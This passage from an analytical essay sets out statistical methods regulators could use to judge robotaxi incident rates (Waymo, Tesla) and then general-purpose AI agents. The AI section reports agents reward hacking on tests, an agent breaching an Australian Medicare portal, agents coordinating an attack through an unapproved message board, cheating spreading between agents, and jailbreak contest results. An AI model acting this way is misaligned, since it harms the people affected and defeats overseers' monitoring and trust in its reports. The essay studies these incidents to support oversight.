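Waymo answered the criticism with its overall record. It reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. These figures imply about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. With the K of 6 million miles calculated earlier for injury crashes, Waymo's own record gets a weight of 98 percent. The probability that its rate exceeds the human one is negligible for any plausible K.

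The closed-lane entries hardly change this result. The fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March, when its total mileage had just passed 220 million according to Waymo (2026), and the end of June. At that pace, it would have covered about 22 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Even if all 11 entries in that period had injured someone, they would have added only 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. The overall rate would have been about 1.2, still less than a third of the human rate.

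A regulator that divides by all of Waymo's miles will therefore find no reason to act. But most of those miles were on ordinary streets, where a car can't enter a closed freeway lane, so they were not exposure to this hazard. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page described its human benchmarks as benchmarks for surface streets. The entries also caused no collisions, so the crash count excludes them. Waymo's claim to have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers can be true while its cars have a dangerous fault on freeways.

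Many of the miles also come from older software and vehicles, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua.

### Counting encounters with closed lanes

The right exposure is the number of encounters, meaning times a driverless Waymo came to a closed freeway lane that it could have entered. To judge the rate of entries per encounter, a regulator needs a limit. If the regulator would accept one severe injury per million encounters and thinks one entry in 100 would severely injure someone, most likely a road worker, the limit is one entry per 10,000 encounters.

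No company publishes such a rate, so the regulator has to set the reference class by judgement. We assume that similar fleets average one entry per 20,000 encounters, half the limit, with the same relative spread as in the running example. K is then 80,000 encounters, and the prior is equivalent to 4 entries in 80,000 encounters. The regulator adds Waymo's 11 entries in N encounters to the prior. The table shows the values of N at which the decision changes.

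| K (encounters) | Restrict if N is below | Tolerable if N is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 128,000 | 162,000 |
| 80,000 | 101,000 | 139,000 |
| 160,000 | 65,000 | 107,000 |

Between the two numbers, the probability of exceeding the limit is too low to impose restrictions but too high to lift them.

Nobody outside Waymo knows N, but one published figure gives a rough idea. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* cites the company's statement that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That is about 400,000 times in 40 days, apparently on all kinds of road. For the rate to be tolerable with a K of 80,000, more than a third of those passes would have to involve closed freeway lanes. This seems unlikely, since Potter reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas.

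If the true share was one in ten, N is 40,000 and the probability of exceeding the limit is 77 percent. This probability ranges from 38 to 98 percent across the three values of K, so the regulator should restrict freeway driving in every case. Waymo would then need about 99,000 further encounters without an entry to bring the probability below 5 percent. At 1,000 encounters a day, that would take more than three months, unless the company could show that it had repaired the fault.

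The least certain number in this calculation is the share of entries that would hurt someone. None of the 24 cars that entered closed lanes in 2026 injured anybody, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a share as high as one in eight. At that share, the limit would be one entry per 125,000 encounters, and the rate would be tolerable only if the cars had more than 1.7 million encounters. Waymo's cars did not pass that many work zones of any kind in the period. A regulator could narrow this uncertainty by asking how fast each car was going and how close it came to workers.

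The share of entries that cause a severe injury also affects the legal test for an imminent hazard. If an investigation took a month, freeway driving at the autumn pace would have added about eight entries. The chance of at least one severe injury is 8 percent if one entry in 100 causes one, but 64 percent if one in eight does. A lawyer could dispute whether 8 percent is a "substantial likelihood", but would find 64 percent much harder to dispute.

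All these figures count the 11 cars as 11 separate incidents. The three cars of 9 November may have met the same cones on the same night, in which case the event rule would count them as one incident. The regulator would then have to measure exposure by the number of different closures, not the number of cars that passed them. Otherwise, a thousand cars passing one clearly marked closure would count as a thousand tests of the software.

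It is also unclear how much of the record the DMV had on 11 November. Its public statements about the autumn mentioned only the three cars near Burlingame and the one that tried to pass the patrol cars. With three entries instead of 11, the regulator in this example would restrict the fleet only if its cars had encountered fewer than 11,000 closures, rather than fewer than 101,000. Entering a closed lane without hitting anything does not trigger a federal crash report, so the other entries became public through the recall. To use this method, a regulator would have to require companies to report both how many closures their cars encounter and how many they enter.

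### Whether the first recall worked

The DMV stressed that the hazard had returned after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. A regulator can test that claim without knowing N, because it needs only the ratio of encounters before the recall to encounters after it.

Thirteen cars entered closed lanes in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. If the June update had cut the rate of entry per closure encountered by 90 percent, and the cars had met closures as often as before, the regulator should have expected 1.4 entries in the 40 days from 1 October. The chance of 11 or more would be less than one in a million. For that chance to reach even 5 percent, the cars would have had to meet closures about 4.5 times as often as in the spring. Entries that came in groups make both figures less certain, and freeway driving may have increased. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing the number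 of encounters in each period, but the simplest reading is that the update did much less than Waymo had hoped.

In a parallel case, NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Given that history, a regulator should require more evidence than usual before discounting old incidents because of a new Waymo update.

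The DMV's order fit the evidence well because it stopped only the freeway driving, where the fault appeared. This also limited what would be lost if the order was a mistake, since Sataua reports that Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. No one has measured how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so the regulator can't tell whether the freeway trips that replace Waymo's are safer.

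Waymo then halted driverless freeway rides in every state but continued testing with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November it filed the second recall, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers reports that by the end of the month Waymo still had no remedy beyond keeping them off freeways. The DMV wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not announced a date or said how much driving would count as proof.

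### Tesla: when the mileage decides the answer

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA. Journalists extrapolated from a chart of paid miles in Tesla's financial results and estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles. That gives 17.5 crashes per million miles, three times Waymo's rate in Jang's data.

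But if Tesla's chart left out miles without passengers, and those miles made up about the same share as in Waymo's fleet, the cars had driven about 1.5 million miles in total.

| Miles driven | Observed rate per million miles | Estimated rate | Probability of exceeding the limit | Range for other values of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 17.5 | 11.9 | 57% | 25–86% |
| 1.5 million | 9.2 | 8.0 | 6% | 2–15% |

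With the lower mileage, the method would lead to suspension of the fleet at the central K and at least a restriction at any other K. With the higher mileage, it would lead to closer reporting at most. The count is large enough to matter, and the outcome depends on the missing mileage.

Tesla's count may understate the danger compared with Waymo's driverless record, because Tesla employees could stop the cars. Tesla had also asked NHTSA to withhold its crash narratives.

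In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed months late, mostly about cars with driver assistance. Tesla blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. In October the agency began investigating nearly 2.9 million Tesla cars after reports that some had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road while using driver-assistance software. That software is closely related to the robotaxis' software, so the investigation could reveal a shared fault. The incidents don't belong in the robotaxi count, though, because they happened in private cars with a human driver responsible.

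Texas did not require a state permit when these 14 crashes happened, so no state official had to decide whether to suspend one.

### Rates, faults and candour

| Case | Probability of exceeding the limit | Response from the rate alone | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, November 2021 | 3–9% | None | Driverless testing suspended |
| Cruise, October 2023 | 5.5% | None | Driverless permits suspended |
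| Waymo, November 2026, all miles | About 0% | None | See next row |
| Waymo, November 2026, if its cars met 40,000 freeway closures | 77% | Suspend freeway driving | Freeway driving barred |
| Tesla, January 2026 | 6–57% | None to suspension, depending on mileage | No state permit to suspend |

The table uses the central K throughout. Crash or injury rates would not have led a regulator to act against any of the three companies that the DMV stopped. The DMV acted against Pony.ai because a car had failed on its own and nobody yet knew why. It stopped Cruise largely because it no longer trusted what the company told it, and it restricted Waymo because a known fault remained after attempts to correct it. These grounds correspond closely to the exceptions that let a regulator bypass the estimate, so the exceptions have so far accounted for nearly all of the DMV's actions in California.

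The rate would still have been useful because it would have shown the DMV that a single crash was weak evidence about Pony.ai's fleet as a whole, and that Cruise's one terrible injury did not prove an intolerable injury rate. For Waymo, comparing entries before and after the recall lets the company check and contest the word "recurring". It also gives both sides a number to negotiate over when Waymo asks to return to freeways.

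These cases probably understate how often rates matter, because three of the four come from a list of companies that a regulator stopped. An agency notices a dragged pedestrian or a viral video without any statistics. A fleet that has twice as many ordinary crashes as its peers, each with a different cause, may never attract that attention. Tesla may or may not have such a record, and knowing its true mileage would largely settle the question.

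## Applying the method to general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can answer questions, write software or, when its developer gives it tools, work for hours as an agent that changes files and sends messages. Its use has no simple measure like a car's mileage, so a regulator could count the harms it causes but would struggle to say how much use produced them. Even so, lawmakers have begun to require incident reports, and several governments have blocked AI services.

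### Reporting duties and powers to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act grants the strongest powers. It requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A voluntary code of practice, which most large developers have signed, adds reporting deadlines.

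| Law | Reporting duty applies from | Deadline | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
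| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. New York's legislature originally banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

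None of these laws requires a company reporting an incident to state how much people used the model. Under SB 53, a report has to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The EU comes closer, because the Commission considers the number of registered users when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. It can also demand further information from developers, so it could ask for exposure data.

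The American definitions also leave out most of the incidents that would build a useful record. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A regulator there might go years without a report, and could then learn little about smaller failures from the rule of three.

Withdrawal works only for models that run on the developer's own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run a copy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can strip the safeguards from such a model and nobody can recall it. For these models, the regulator has to decide before release, when there is no incident record.

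### Why governments have blocked AI services

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, so OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told users too little, produced inaccurate information about people and did not check ages. It also cited a data leak ten days earlier. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after making changes. In January 2025 the same authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek because it found the company's answers about its use of data insufficient.

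Indonesia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, on 10 January 2026. Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within days. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Indonesia's communications minister called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia's regulator cited repeated misuse, including images of children, and said that X and xAI's responses to its notices relied mainly on users reporting abuse. All three countries restored access by early February after the companies promised or introduced safeguards.

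None of these decisions relied on an incident rate. Italy acted on legal breaches, and the countries that blocked Grok acted on a fault that anyone could reproduce. A reproducible fault is one of the grounds for bypassing the estimate.

Later that month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced in 11 days. It estimated that 3 million were sexualised and about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so its sampling error is about 10 percent. But the group did not see the users' requests and could not say how many images showed real people who had not consented. An outsider could estimate these rates because Grok posted its images publicly, whereas most conversations with AI models are private.

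### Choosing a unit of exposure

Different hazards need different units, as they do for vehicles.

| Unit of exposure | Hazard it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm that builds up, such as emotional dependence | One person sends a message a week, another a thousand |
| Conversations | Dangerous advice | Some last for one message, others for weeks |
| Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write | Few hazards, but useful for measuring total activity | A wordier model looks safer |
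| Agent tasks | Deleted files, broken instructions | A task may be renaming a file or rebuilding a program |
| Agent hours | Unsupervised access to sensitive systems | A faster model looks more dangerous |

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks, and an update halves the time each task takes. Its incident rate per hour doubles, even though its rate per task stays the same. Tasks are therefore usually a better unit than hours for measuring an agent's incident rate, provided the regulator separates short tasks from long ones.

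Companies publish some usage totals. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Google said that its products processed more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. These figures combine many model versions and kinds of use, so a regulator can't match them to a particular model's incidents.

OpenAI can measure more than this. In the same month, it estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the choice of unit changes the rate by a factor of seven. Those signs aren't incidents that ChatGPT caused, but a company that can count them can presumably count incidents too.

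### Nineteen incidents, and no denominator

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

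OpenAI's agents had 1.9 published incidents per million hours if the 19 cases came from 10 million agent hours, but 0.019 if they came from a billion. If all 19 were independent, the chance error in the count would be about 23 percent, so nearly all the uncertainty would come from not knowing the hours. A cluster in May and June might mean that a particular version was worse, that agents worked more in those months, or that staff searched those months more carefully.

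The count may also be incomplete, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish. A regulator calculating a rate in August would have missed the Medicare breach. Other lists have different limitations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took 18 of the cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from its own tests and left out some of the cheating it had found there. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has 3,607 unverified reports from public posts, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. If the number of posts doubles next year, that could be because twice as many people are using agents.

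These lists are useful for finding faults to investigate, but a regulator that divided them by a guess at usage would penalise openness.

### Copies that fail together

Every copy of a model has the same weights and so the same faults. Incidents involving different copies become dependent when one trigger reaches many copies at once, or when one copy's behaviour influences another's. A shared fault alone doesn't make them dependent, as with the left-turn fault in a robotaxi fleet.

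*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Under the event rule, the attack is one incident, with a chance error of 100 percent. An analyst who counted each agent as an independent incident would underestimate the error at 3 percent.

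*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how reward hacking spreads among AI agents. Reward hacking, or cheating, means passing the automatic check on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Rejecting a cheat did little to stop cheating from spreading. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated.

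The same model can have a low incident rate when its copies work alone and a high one when they see each other's work. A regulator should keep separate records for the two conditions, just as it would for driving on city streets and on motorways.

### Misuse and hidden harm

People who want a model to do something harmful search for its weak points, whereas drivers don't search for the one junction that a robotaxi handles badly. The security company Gray Swan pays volunteers to attack models in public contests. In the November 2026 contest, which Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* summarises, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8 percent of the time. The average entrant made about 1,260 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 2.8 percent chance of success, almost anyone who tried that often would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people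 did, with an average of 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up early, but the pattern also fits people finding a weakness and reusing it.

Such harm has no steady rate to estimate. If somebody posts a working method online, successful misuse may jump overnight even though the model hasn't changed. Ordinary use also lowers the rate. A model with 1,000 successful misuses in a billion conversations has a rate of one per million, and a billion more conversations about homework would halve that rate without making anybody safer. Attempted misuse is a better denominator, but a company can count only the attempts it recognises.

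Much of the harm may never enter the count, because an agent that has cheated hands over work that looks finished, whereas a car crash leaves visible damage. Asking the agent about its cheating is unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models in AISI's tests called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. Cheating is also hard to find in the logs. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes Meta's HackBench, a benchmark in which models search 169 agent logs for cheating. A log has 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheats found with the share of accusations that were correct.

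False alarms matter more when incidents are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 causes serious harm and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. The monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for each real incident, so people have to check the flags before counting them as incidents.

METR's list is somewhat reassuring because none of the agents on it took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But that helps a regulator only if the company monitors its agents and reports what it finds.

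### Using safety tests as exposure

A tester knows exactly how many times a model has run and can give every model the same tasks. The tester can also plant opportunities to cheat in ways that a program can detect reliably, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) proposes.

Gray Swan's tracker shows how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. Faisal explains that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

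The tracker's front page and Faisal's article give 12 of the 20 rates: 0.8, 1.1, 4.1, 4.1, 8.0, 14.1, 16.6, 18.6, 19.5, 44.1, 50.9 and 62.8 percent. They are enough for a rough estimate of K, the exposure at which a model's own record gets half the weight. A run either involves cheating or doesn't, so for a model with a true rate of p the process variance is p(1 − p). Its average over the 12 models is 0.122. The observed rates have a variance of 0.0435, part of which is chance. With 25 scenarios and five runs of each, every model has at least 125 runs, so

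B = 0.0435 − 0.122/125 = 0.0426

K = 0.122 / 0.0426 = 2.9 runs

After 125 runs, a model's own record gets 98 percent of the weight, and the reference class gets very little because its members' cheating rates differ so much. Those rates average 20 percent, but the average is a poor guide to whether the next model will cheat in 1 percent of runs or 60 percent. Including the eight missing rates would probably raise K slightly, since neither the highest nor the lowest rate is among them.

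Choosing a narrower class doesn't solve the problem. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent, so an old version's record may be a poor guide to a new one. Testing the new model is simpler. A robotaxi company needs months to drive another million miles, but testers can run another 125 tasks quickly, so they have much less need to borrow data from other models.

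### Repeats are weak evidence

The calculation treats all 125 runs as independent, which they are not. A model that finds a tempting shortcut in a scenario will often take it again on the next attempt. If each scenario has r runs and the results within it have a correlation of ρ, N runs are worth only

N / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, Gray Swan's 125 runs are worth about 42. Running each scenario 100 times instead of five would raise that only to about 50, so new scenarios are much more valuable than extra repeats.

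In the extreme case, all five runs of a scenario always agree, and each model has only 25 independent results.

| Assumption | K | Weight of own record | Estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra | Estimate for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs independent | 2.9 runs | 98% | 1.2% | 61.8% |
| Five repeats count as one | 3.2 scenarios, or 16 runs | 89% | 3.0% | 58.0% |

The gap between these two models remains under either assumption, but comparisons between closer values are less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, so a limit of 5 percent would fall inside it.

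K can differ greatly between tests, so a regulator can't take it from one test and use it in another. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 and GPT-5.5 in 54. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were 9.1 and 7.8 percent. If those two also had 475 runs each and all runs were independent, K is about 210 runs, and each model's own record gets 69 percent of the weight. These five models come from two developers and behave much more alike than Gray Swan's 20. If their runs instead came in groups of five with identical outcomes, chance alone could explain all the differences between the models.

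### From test rates to rates in use

Small changes to a test can greatly change its result. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent under ordinary instructions to 8.5 percent when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, although four models cheated more after a warning.

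The definition of cheating also matters. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured its ability to play chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, the model did not use one in any of five attempts. An official who saw only the first result might conclude that the model ignores rules, when it may have interpreted the instructions as allowing the program.

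Measured rates also depend on how much the monitor detects. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cheating, and NIST, the US standards institute, gives a similar warning about its own review of agent tests. A regulator comparing two models should therefore make sure that the same monitor was used for both.

Even perfectly measured test rates can rank models in the wrong order if the test's mix of tasks differs from that of ordinary use. Here are two hypothetical models.

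| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate when no honest solution exists | 40% | 10% |
| Cheating rate on other tasks | 1% | 5% |
| Rate in a test where half the tasks have no honest solution | 20.5% | 7.5% |
| Rate in use, where one task in 50 has none | 1.8% | 5.1% |

Model A looks almost three times as bad as the other model in the test, but it is much safer in use. The regulator can correct for this mismatch if the tester publishes a rate for each kind of task and the company reports how common each kind is.

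Tests are also too small to rule out rare disasters. By the rule of three, 125 independent runs without an incident show only that the incident rate is probably below 2.4 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million such runs. A regulator can reasonably use a bad test result to demand an explanation or to restrict what agents may do without supervision, but a good result can't replace the record from actual use.

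### The minimum data

To calculate an incident rate, a regulator would have to require companies to report monthly exposure for each version of a model, in units suited to the hazard. For agents, this means the number of tasks, separated by length, the tools available and whether the agent could communicate with other agents. Companies should report internal testing separately because the Hugging Face attack, for example, began during a cybersecurity test, so its rate should not be calculated from the number of tasks customers gave their agents. A change to a model's safeguards or standing instructions should count as a new version, since either can change its behaviour as much as retraining.

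Each incident report would need the model version, the dates when the incident happened and when the company discovered it, the harm, the trigger, and the number of copies and users involved. Without the trigger, nobody can group incidents into events. The definition of an incident also has to include outcomes less serious than death and injury, or the record will be almost empty. A sensible threshold for agents would include any unauthorised access to an outside system, which would cover the Medicare breach.

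The regulator also needs to know how thoroughly the company looked for incidents. Every month, independent auditors could examine a random sample of agent tasks, with personal details removed, and report how many incidents they found. If they checked 30,000 tasks and found none, the incident rate would probably be below one in 10,000. If their methods caught only 65 percent of incidents, that limit would rise to about one in 6,500. Auditors should measure this detection rate by planting known incidents in the sample. For misuse, they would need a second sample from conversations the company's filters had flagged, because a random sample would contain very few attempts at misuse.

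Finally, testers would have to release results for each scenario and run, along with the instructions they gave the model. Once several models have both test results and audited records from use, a regulator could check whether the tests predict harm. The European Commission could probably demand most of the companies' data under its existing power to request information, while California and New York would probably need new legislation.
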